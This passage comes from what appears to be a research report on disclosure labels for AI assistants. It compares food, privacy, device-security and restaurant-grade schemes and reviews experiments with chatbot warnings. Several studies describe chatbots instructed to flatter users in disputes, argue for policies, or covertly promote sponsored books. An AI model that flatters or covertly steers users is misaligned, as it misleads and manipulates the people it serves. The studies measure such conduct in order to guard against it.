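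Knowing that AI assistants sometimes make things up, like knowing that soft drinks contain sugar, doesn't tell people which product is worst. A label could still be useful if users' guesses about particular assistants were wrong and the assistants differed enough in this respect.

A label's designers could check this before launch by copying the Argentine survey. They would ask users to guess each assistant's score on each behaviour, then compare the guesses with the test results. Behaviours that users already judge accurately could move to the detailed layer, leaving room on the front for those they misjudge. Ten models are too few for a precise correlation, but the survey would still show whether users expect the worst performers to be among the best.

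If every score below 60% triggered a warning, almost every current model would probably carry one for learning. Separate cut-offs for each behaviour would distinguish between models better. Chile's legislators considered separate limits for each type of food but rejected them, partly because shoppers might misjudge how healthy a product was in absolute terms. Similarly, an assistant with a poor score for learning could earn a green light because other assistants scored worse. Printing the pass rate next to the colour would make this easier to spot.

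## Disclosure in privacy, security and service quality

Privacy, security and service quality are closer to the case of AI assistants than food is, but labels in these areas have a weaker record than food labels. Any laboratory can measure the sugar in a cereal. It is harder to check what an app does with its users' data or how well a baby monitor resists hackers, and companies often fill in these labels themselves. The best-known success is the restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles, which public inspectors award.

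### Clearer privacy notices

Website privacy policies are hard to read, so Kelley, Cranor and colleagues designed a standardized table of a company's data practices, modeled on the nutrition panel. In an online experiment with 789 people, they compared this table and two shorter versions with full-text policies and with layered policies, which put a summary in front of the full text. Participants found information faster and more accurately with the standardized formats and enjoyed reading them more.

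Not every short format helps. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* tested 749 internet users on the policies of six companies. People answered faster with layered policies than with ordinary prose, but less accurately. A brief bulleted report improved accuracy on the harder questions, but no format let people understand the companies' practices reliably. These results are another reason to make the front layer of a layered behaviour label accurate.

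Both experiments tested participants, which gave them a reason to study the policies. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) examined whether clearer notices also change what people do. They tried the drafting techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend, as well as warning boxes that listed only the least expected practices. Among other things, they measured how willing people were to disclose personal information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) quotes their conclusion that none of the techniques "help inform respondents or affect their behavior".

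The two expected this result, since Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book on the failure of mandated disclosure. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data, to allay suspicion. That makes it harder to attribute the result to selective analysis, though the study's design could still have been poor at detecting an effect.

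The experiment is mainly evidence against the hope that people will use an assistant more carefully once a notice describes its faults in plain words. It is weaker evidence about how people choose between products, because a notice about one company's practices gives them nothing to compare. Even the evidence on use is mixed, since the fuller notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment did change how people responded. This may be because a bot's hidden aim is more specific and more surprising than most of what a privacy notice contains.

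### Apple's privacy labels

In late 2020, Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store that list the kinds of data each app collects. Developers fill in the labels and Apple doesn't vet them, according to *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), which compares the labels with apps' privacy policies. Apple based its design on the work of Kelley's group but didn't follow some of the group's advice. The label is far down an app's page, where people may not see it before they install the app, and users can't compare the labels of different apps.

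*Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) reviews the early research. In one interview study of 24 iPhone users, most had not known that the labels existed. They found the examples useful once they saw them, although some thought them vague and many doubted their accuracy. Kelley's group, by contrast, had found that people assumed somebody was verifying the information and would sooner think they had misunderstood a label than that it was wrong. An unchecked label may therefore mislead people who trust it, while those who distrust it have no reason to use it.

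A comparison of 1,759 iPhone apps before and after privacy labels were introduced found that the labels did not match what the apps did. It also found no sign that developers had changed how their apps used data in response. Some of the errors in the labels may have been unintentional. Another team interviewed 12 developers about the difficulty of filling in the labels and recommended clearer definitions and software that checks the entries automatically.

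*Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) counted 18,698 apps whose developers changed their privacy labels, and the new labels tended to report more data collection. Either the first labels had understated it or the apps had begun to collect more. Developers faced no penalty for getting a label wrong, and people who already had an app received no notice when its label changed. Users of AI assistants would have the same problem, since a developer can replace the model behind an assistant overnight. A new grade would have to appear inside the assistant to reach people who chose it under the old grade.

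The labels may still have reduced demand. Bian, Ma and Tang compared the iPhone and Android versions of the same apps and found that downloads of the iPhone versions fell after the labels appeared. This is surprising, because most of the interviewed users had never noticed the labels. Apple was also restricting how apps could track people around the same time, so the labels' effect is hard to isolate.

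Better design could make privacy labels easier to understand. In an experiment with 200 people, a colour-coded grid helped users answer questions about an app's data practices faster and more accurately than Apple's current label did. But a clearer layout cannot correct a false declaration, and would probably lead more people to believe it.

### Security labels for connected devices

A shopper can't tell by looking at a security camera whether a stranger could take it over. In purchase experiments by Emami-Naeini and colleagues, people were willing to pay more for connected devices whose labels showed better security and privacy practices. This suggests that many people value security when they can see it. But the experiments drew attention to the label more than a shop shelf would, so as with the French food labels, the results are a poor guide to actual sales.

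In 2020 Singapore launched a security labelling scheme for devices with four levels. The lower two rest on the manufacturer's own declaration, which lets small manufacturers join cheaply. The upper two also require tests by an approved laboratory. The drawback is that a device at a low level may be less secure than one at a high level, or its maker may not have paid for the tests.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the framework for the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary seal, in March 2024. According to the FCC (2024), the mark indicates to buyers that a product meets minimum cybersecurity standards, and a scannable code next to it leads to a registry with details about the product. Independent laboratories would test the products.

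The programme is still not ready for shoppers more than three years after the government announced it. The FCC paused it in June 2025 over the Chinese ties of UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead it, as Broadband Breakfast (2026) reports in *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator*. UL Solutions stepped down that December, and the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance to replace it in April 2026. The commissioner in charge now wants labels on products in 2027. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the security requirements, testing methods and registry still have to be worked out.

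The FCC is still deciding how long a Cyber Trust Mark certificate should last. Nextgov's *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that a stakeholder committee recommended renewal every five years, to limit the burden on manufacturers. The FCC's security bureau prefers three years because threats change quickly, and the agency is considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home cameras and products for children. The public can comment until 23 December 2026. Either period would be far too long for an AI assistant. A behaviour label would need to give the version tested and the test date, and a new model would need its own test before it could carry the old grade.

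Wiley also points out that manufacturers would be making a public claim about their security with no legal protection if it proved wrong, because the FCC declined to create a "safe harbor" for participants. This risk, the reverse of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's worry that disclosure shields companies from liability, could discourage firms from joining a voluntary scheme. For the same reason, a developer might hesitate to display a good grade for emotional dependence, particularly if a user's family could later cite it in court.

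### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. An inspector starts at 100 and deducts points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card shows the numerical score instead of a letter.

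Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors arrived at random times, so some restaurants received a card months before others, which helped Jin and Leslie separate the effect of the cards from other changes. The county's 88 incorporated cities could also decide whether to make display compulsory. Until a city did so, its restaurants received a card but did not have to display it.

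| Estimated effect of the cards | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue of B-grade restaurants | +0.7% | Not clearly different from A |
| Revenue of C-grade restaurants | −1% | Not clearly different from A |

An A in the window was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its inspection scores. Diners may well have cared about hygiene, but they could not see the scores.

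Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the three years, but Jin and Leslie attribute only 4.4 points of that increase to compulsory cards. A change in the scoring rules in July 1997, before the cards existed, added about eight points, presumably without making kitchens cleaner. Revising ImpactBench's metrics could similarly create a false appearance of progress unless the project retested older models under the new rules.

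Inspectors might also have become more lenient once a bad grade could drive customers away from a restaurant. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illness with other digestive disorders. They estimated that the grade cards had reduced admissions by 20%.

### The dispute over the health effect

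This became one of the most influential findings in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the health result in 61% of the debates it identified. The three researchers had planned to use hospital admissions as an outcome in a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They found that even a 20% reduction in admissions would be hard to detect there, and went back to the earlier data to find out why the drop in Los Angeles had been so visible.

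They reproduced the original estimate, then extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer series revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contaminated eggs from a single large ranch, and was subsiding when the grades arrived. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, had a similar decline:

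| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County, grades from January 1998 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County, no grades | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if those had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its grading, so the method should have shown no effect. Instead, it showed admissions falling by about 24%, close to the 27% it gave for Los Angeles in the same data. The original calculation also assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, they found no clear effect.

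Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same issue of the journal. They maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but report that the fall is pronounced only against the central and northern parts of the state and is not statistically significant against the rest of Southern California. For the grades to explain the whole decline, they would have had to prevent illness in counties that never adopted them. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) question the grades' effect in the title of their response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*.

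The re-analysis does not rule out a health benefit from the grades. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. Los Angeles County had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, so a single outbreak could hide any change due to cleaner kitchens. Researchers who tried to judge an AI label by suicides or psychiatric admissions would have the same difficulty, and would do better to measure more common outcomes as well.

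Evidence from New York is more favourable. A study by Firestone and Hedberg, summarised in Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), found that after the city introduced letter grades, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. This also compares one city with its surroundings, so anything else that changed in the city at that time could have contributed.

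Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue finding is stronger, because it shows that diners responded to the posted grade whether or not the inspector had been generous. The rise in scores has lost its main support, the health data that Jin and Leslie relied on to show that kitchens had really become cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project also reports some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient over time, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

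The hygiene grades therefore support disclosure less strongly than Dranove and Jin or Fung, Graham and Weil thought. The remaining evidence shows that the grades changed where people spent their money, while the improvement in hygiene is plausible but unproven.

### Which features matter

| | Apple's privacy labels | Cyber Trust Mark, as planned | Los Angeles grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people see first | A list of data types | A seal | One letter |
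| Where they see it | Far down the app's page | On the product | In the restaurant window |
| Who checks it | Nobody | Independent laboratories | County inspectors |
| Effect on producers | No change in data use among 1,759 apps | None yet | Higher scores, perhaps cleaner kitchens |

The Los Angeles grades differ from Apple's labels in every row, so we can't tell from a simple comparison which difference mattered. The grades also concern something diners already worried about, especially after the hidden-camera report. Many people say they value privacy, but they may want a particular app enough to use it despite a worrying privacy label.

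Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment suggests that simplicity isn't enough on its own. Some Los Angeles cities left the display of restaurant grade cards voluntary. Their restaurants had the same inspectors and cards as those in cities that required display, but an A was worth less and a B or C did no clear harm, which shows how much placement matters. Jin and Leslie suspect that residents didn't know display was optional, and so had no reason to be suspicious of a missing card. This is another case in which buyers failed to treat a lack of disclosure as bad news.

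No comparison here isolates the effect of independent checking on people's choices. The argument for checking rests on the Apple labels, which show what can happen without it. A developer risks little by exaggerating a grade that nobody checks, and users can't tell an accurate B from an inflated A. However, checking every claim may be unnecessary. Random audits of developers' own declarations, with a penalty for false ones, would cost much less and still give developers a reason to be accurate.

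Like the restaurant grades, the AI Nutrition Label uses letters and outside testing. Some of its rows also describe things people worry about, such as invented facts or unsafe advice, though "promotes agency" may mean little to a new user. But the label doesn't appear where people choose an assistant. App stores and AI companies control those places, and a company with a poor grade has no reason to display it there. It may take a legal requirement, as in Los Angeles, to get the grades displayed.

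## Experiments with labels on AI chatbots

Researchers have tested several parts of a behaviour label on AI chatbots, but apparently never a complete label. Showing energy grades next to two chatbots changed which one many people chose. Warnings during a conversation lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did less to reduce its influence on them. Notices worked better when they described the chatbot's goal than when they only identified it as an AI.

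### A grade at the moment of choice

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) tested a label at the point where people choose a chatbot. They recruited 365 working adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and offered each two chatbots.

Both chatbots had the same invented name, so brand could not influence participants. One had five out of five stars for performance and the other had three. A control group of 192 people saw only the stars. The other 173 people also saw energy grades in the style of the European energy label, which runs from A to G. The five-star chatbot had an F and the three-star chatbot had a B.

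In the control group, 4.7% of people chose the three-star chatbot, compared with 39.3% of those who saw the energy grades. The difference was 35 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 27 to 42).

The grades seem to have let people act on values they already had. Environmental attitudes made no clear difference to choices in the control group, but the grades had a stronger effect on people with greener attitudes. A score for emotional dependence could similarly help parents who already worry about it but can't tell which assistants encourage it.

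The experiment removed almost every obstacle in the chain model of switching. Participants could hardly miss the grades, and the format is familiar in Britain. They had no history with either chatbot to lose, and they saw the two side by side. The 35-point effect is therefore best read as an estimate of how many people will act on a label when there are few other obstacles. Klesel and Messer expect a smaller effect in everyday use. Even in the experiment, 61% of the people who saw the grades chose the five-star chatbot with the F.

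### A lower rating for the same model

Participants then used their chatbot and rated it. Both options secretly ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, yet people who had picked the three-star chatbot liked it less. The table covers only the 173 people who saw the energy grades.

| Median rating | Chose five stars, energy grade F (105 people) | Chose three stars, energy grade B (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
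| Satisfaction | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Quality | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. People expected a weaker chatbot, so they experienced one.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show that the energy grade caused the penalty. The three stars are a more obvious reason to expect poor answers than a B for energy. The two groups also chose their own chatbots, and people who pick an efficient product may be harsher judges in general. A better test would assign people to a chatbot at random and vary only the label.

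If labels do lower ratings, a behaviour label could undermine some of the choices it encourages. Someone might pick the invented assistant Birch for its 81% on dependence, notice its 69% on flattery, and then underrate how convincing its answers are. A trial that recorded only the first choice would miss a later switch back to Alder.

### Warnings about flattery

A warning about flattery comes closer to a row of a behaviour label than an energy grade does. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested two such warnings on 2,610 people, also from Prolific. Each participant had been in a real dispute, for example over excluding somebody or meddling in somebody else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions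 as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The other three groups each saw a different banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The identity notice read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery warning identified the chatbot as an AI and continued: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The harm warning repeated the flattery warning and added that such behaviour has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

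Participants then rated the chatbot. They also judged whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, put things right or change something about themselves.

The identity notice had no detectable effect on any of these measures. The flattery warning lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by an effect size (*d*) of 0.18, and the harm warning by 0.16. Each warning lowered both trust in the chatbot's performance and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. These effects are small, and with about 650 people per group, an effect of 0.11 is only just distinguishable from zero.

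The warnings had less effect on how people judged their own behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that mattered, and they called a warning ineffective only if its 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement that large. Positive numbers in this table are improvements.

| Banner | Less sure of having been in the right | More willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|
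| Identity notice | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Flattery warning | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Harm warning | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Only two of the six results clearly meet the rule, those for the identity notice and the harm warning on making amends. The intervals for both flattery-related warnings in the middle column extend well past 0.15, so a small but worthwhile benefit remains possible. The harm warning's 0.09 is also close to the 0.11 change in perceived objectivity that the researchers count as real.

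The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence. The evidence that warnings change opinions without changing influence is strongest for making amends, where the harm warning reduced moral trust but had almost no effect on influence.

Every participant talked with the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced them or how much of that influence the warnings removed. Ibrahim and colleagues rely on earlier work for the finding that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair conflicts. The experiment also recorded only whether participants said they were willing to make amends, with no follow-up to see who had apologised.

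The effect was probably weak partly because people felt about as understood, validated and cared for with a warning as without one. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite research in which flattery from other humans influenced people who recognised it as insincere. Some participants may have accepted that chatbots flatter people but assumed that this one was right about them.

Both warnings made people less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, by 0.15 for the flattery warning and 0.11 for the harm warning. This may be the most useful result for a behaviour label. The participants had no other chatbot to choose, but a label that compared assistants could direct people to one that flatters less, which would protect them better than trying to resist flattery while reading it.

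### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment compared a notice that disclosed what a chatbot was with a fuller notice that also stated its purpose. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for one of 60 policies. The identity notice barely changed its influence (a shift of 13.1 points, against 12.6 without a notice), while the fuller notice halved it.

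Of the participants who saw the identity notice, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but it added little to what they already knew. Almost 30% of those who saw no notice even thought they remembered one.

The fuller notice was a card shown before the chat that warned, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It gave the chatbot's instructions, the position it would defend, and its method, which was to present facts and expert opinions. The card stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and a shorter version of the warning remained visible during the chat.

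People who saw this notice wrote slightly more messages than the control group after the two compulsory rounds, an average of 3.4 against 3.0, rather than leaving early. They rated the chatbot 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who saw only the identity notice did, but not clearly more annoying. They also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, which gives a campaign a reason to change its methods even if the chatbot still persuades some people.

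Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the notice mattered, because everyone in that group saw all of it. They also chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so the notice had plenty of influence to reduce. The notice's estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 issues, so a few unusual topics probably didn't produce the result. In practice, such a notice would also depend on the campaign describing its instructions truthfully.

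A shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had a less encouraging result. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a real book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so about 20% of the readers would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
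|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The published margins of error imply an interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1 point. If the chatbot's influence is measured as the share of sponsored choices above the 20% expected by chance, the disclosure removed about 14% of that influence. Even the largest reduction in the interval would remove only about 30%, well short of the halving in the political experiment.

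The difference may come from what people had to lose. Someone who opposes a policy has a reason to resist a chatbot that argues for it, whereas a reader looking for a good novel may not mind that it is sponsored. Participants who used the persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. A "Sponsored" label also doesn't imply that a book is bad, and this disclosure didn't quote the chatbot's instructions. Many people didn't connect the labels with the chatbot's behaviour. People who had seen the labels scored 35% for accuracy in identifying the promoted books, compared with 18% for people who hadn't.

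A label that makes people more suspicious of everything an assistant writes can lead them to dismiss good information as well as bad. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among academic economists on an economic policy. They discussed the policy with ChatGPT, and some first read a warning that its training data favoured the opposing party's sources. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive, even though it was defending the economists' view.

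### Notices about mistakes

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The most direct test of this notice is a randomized trial with medical students, reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that the warning did not change how far the students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

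In an experiment with 400 participants, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. People answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures, first alone and then with advice from an AI. All three methods reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but they generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad. In some settings, people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after ignoring it when they should have trusted it.

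Neither trial shows whether a notice leads people to check answers. Blanchard and colleagues classified 18 studies by what they examined. The three that tested a general warning or disclaimer examined what people finally decided or believed, not whether they checked. Someone may reject a correct answer out of general suspicion, or check a wrong answer and still miss the error. Only a record of what people looked up, and whether they found the mistake, would distinguish these cases.

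Surveys suggest that most people already know what the notice says. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy per cent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking its output, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, though people may overstate a habit that sounds responsible. One respondent who didn't check said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

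Respondents preferred reminders to check answers over reminders that AI makes mistakes. Some asked for information that a behaviour label could provide, such as how often the AI is wrong and which subjects it handles more reliably. About one in nine said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. That habit does little to catch plausible errors, so Kelley and colleagues recommend better checking tools as well as better notices.

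More specific signals can mislead people too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, in words or as a percentage, and others saw icons for the chatbot's sources.

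Among people who saw a confidence signal, the average ratings of the answer's accuracy, from 1 to 5, were:

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Correct answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

The confidence indicator affected participants' ratings as much as whether the answer was correct. The researchers found no sign that its effect differed between right and wrong answers, so an indicator showing high confidence could make a wrong answer more believable. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust, which then depended overwhelmingly on whether the chatbot had been right.

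Warren and colleagues also did not measure whether participants checked the answer, or ask them to make a decision with it. But in their eight preliminary interviews, people interpreted percentages differently, which is a problem for any label that uses them. Some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its work. Users could likewise mistake a 74% pass rate on invented facts for the chance that a particular answer is right.

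The most promising result in the review by Blanchard and colleagues comes from Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, people became better at detecting errors and deciding when to rely on the system. The detailed layer of a behaviour label could offer similar descriptions, though the experiment tested particular tasks, not a general-purpose assistant.

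### Why the results differ

The experiments measured very different outcomes, so this table shows their effects on a common scale to make the contrast easier to see. The effect sizes for the two choice experiments are approximate conversions from percentages.

| Label | When people saw it | Outcome | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy grades | While choosing a chatbot | Choice of the efficient chatbot | 1.4 |
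| Notice of the chatbot's aim and instructions | Before and during the chat | Shift in political opinion | 0.25 |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels | Before and while choosing a book | Choice of a sponsored book | 0.13, not clearly different from zero |
| Flattery and harm warnings | During the chat | Trust in the chatbot | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Flattery and harm warnings | During the chat | Willingness to make amends | −0.01 to 0.06 |

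Much of the difference probably depends on what people had to do with the label. With an energy grade, they made one decision and the benefit followed automatically. A flattery warning required them to discount the chatbot's replies throughout a conversation, without being told which compliments were undeserved. The notice about political persuasion was easier to use because it named the position the chatbot would defend, so people knew which arguments to question.

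The "Sponsored" labels show that being specific and well timed isn't enough. They appeared next to the books while people were choosing, but a persuasive chatbot was recommending those same books, whereas nobody argued against the energy grades. An assistant could similarly weaken a behaviour label. If a user asked Alder about its poor score on dependence, Alder might argue fluently that the score didn't matter. This is another reason to show grades before the conversation starts.

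The energy result also won't carry over to every behaviour. The gap between B and F is obvious, unlike the one between Luna's and Sonnet's grades for flattery. A behaviour label could be more persuasive than an energy label, because a chatbot that invents fewer facts benefits the user, while an efficient one mainly benefits other people. Flattery is a harder case because many users like it.

For people who keep their current assistant, a short description of a weakness may be more useful than a grade. "Often gives way when you insist" is a better guide than "69%" because users can act on it, by asking for the strongest objections before giving their own opinion. No experiment has tested such advice as part of a behaviour label, but it would share the features that seem to have helped in the political experiment and in Cabrera's.

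### From paid participants to everyday users

Most of these experiments paid people for their attention. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% of participants remembered the identity notice, but only 32% of customers in England noticed calorie counts after the law took effect. If 32% of users noticed the fuller notice and it had no effect on the rest, the average reduction in persuasion would be about 2 points instead of 6.8. Some experiments, such as *The Transparency Trap* (2026), did not measure whether participants had read the AI disclaimers being tested. That study had 52 participants and relied on their own ratings.

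The experiment could also understate the effect of labels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to complete at least two rounds of conversation. Outside an experiment, some people would close the window when they saw that a chatbot was meant to change their mind, which would protect them completely from its persuasion. A warning about flattery could likewise have its largest effect on people who never start the conversation.

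The samples leave out some of the people who matter most to supporters of behaviour labels. The main experiments recruited adults, and none focused on people who already depend on a chatbot for company. Most participants used an unfamiliar chatbot only once, and a label may have less influence on someone whose assistant remembers months of conversations.

Nobody knows how long the effects last, because participants saw a label in a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to their notice. An unchanging banner would be especially easy to ignore. A behaviour label might affect choices for longer where it corrects a mistaken belief, as Chile's warnings did with cereals. Repeated warnings could even help users learn to recognise flattery, but a one-session experiment can't test that.

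As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a field trial of a full behaviour label. Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies even on the narrower question of how people respond to errors from an organisation's chatbot. A trial could show grades in the model menu to randomly selected users, then record which assistant they were using several weeks later and whether they had started checking its answers more often.

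The effects of the French food labels shrank by a factor of 17 between the laboratory and the supermarket. If the effect of the energy grades shrank as much in everyday use, it would fall from 35 percentage points to 2. A trial would need about 2,200 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%. That is several times the size of Klesel and Messer's experiment but a tiny fraction of a popular assistant's users. It would be harder to find a company willing to show its customers unflattering grades and publish how they responded.

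## How people choose and keep an AI assistant

In the energy-grade experiment, people chose between two unfamiliar chatbots. In everyday life, a label has to compete with famous brands, free plans, preinstalled apps and long-standing habits. A label on flattery has a further problem, because many people may like being flattered.

### Reasons for choosing an assistant

Cao and colleagues asked their 21 interviewees how they had chosen their AI tools before mentioning security or privacy. Fourteen named popularity, 12 named how well the tool suited their needs, and seven named price. Seven also brought up security or privacy unprompted, but ten said they couldn't find usable information about it when choosing.

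Ten of the 14 people who named popularity took it as a sign that a tool was secure. One reasoned that ChatGPT was so big that any problem would affect everybody else too. This reasoning is somewhat sound, since journalists and researchers look harder at popular products, but it doesn't help people judge which of two popular assistants flatters more. Someone who already judges safety by popularity also has little reason to look for a label.

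Security mattered more once people were using a tool. Ten of the 21 were uneasy about using AI for sensitive purposes such as legal questions or unpublished scripts, and three had cut back on some tools or stopped using them. A behaviour label might likewise influence people more when they are about to ask an assistant something important, weeks after installing it, than when they choose it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) is a larger survey that covers more assistants but mostly reached enthusiasts. It recruited 388 people in late 2025, mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. ChatGPT users rated its interface highest among nine possible reasons for choosing it. The top reason among Claude users was suitability for work, among DeepSeek users it was recommendations from other people, and among Grok users it was a looser content policy.

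None of the nine reasons concerned flattery or emotional dependence, so the survey can't show how much these affect people's choices. Of the 170 answers to its open question about frustrations, 38 mentioned invented facts and only five mentioned sycophancy. Either flattery doesn't bother most of these users or they don't notice it, and a label would help much more in the second case.

Of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and they had used 2.8 on average. This makes it easier for a label to have an effect, because people could act on it without giving up any assistant. Someone who uses both Alder and Birch could take personal disputes to Alder, which flatters less, and keep using Birch for everything else.

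### First impressions and preinstalled assistants

Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, but in their data the first assistant a person uses seems to have a lasting advantage. ChatGPT users who had started with it rated their satisfaction at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for those who had tried another assistant first. People may judge later assistants against the one they learned on. Those who began elsewhere may also have different needs, since nobody assigned them a first assistant at random. If first impressions matter, a label would help most if people saw it before their first conversation.

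Many people never make a deliberate choice. Three of the 21 interviewees mostly used Alexa+, the assistant built into Amazon's devices. A grade in an app store wouldn't reach someone who bought a speaker and used the assistant that came with it, so the grade would have to appear on the box or during set-up.

Preinstallation may also explain part of the largest recent shift in the market. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), from a company that tracks app use, gives these shares of daily US users among the seven leading chatbot apps:

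| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini | about 13% | 25% |
| Grok | 12% | over 15% |

Apptopia points to Google's advantage in building Gemini into Android phones and its search engine. These figures can't separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of improvements in Gemini. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean that people left ChatGPT, since many use several apps. But the figures show that the market can change considerably in six months without a behaviour label.

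### The protests over GPT-4o

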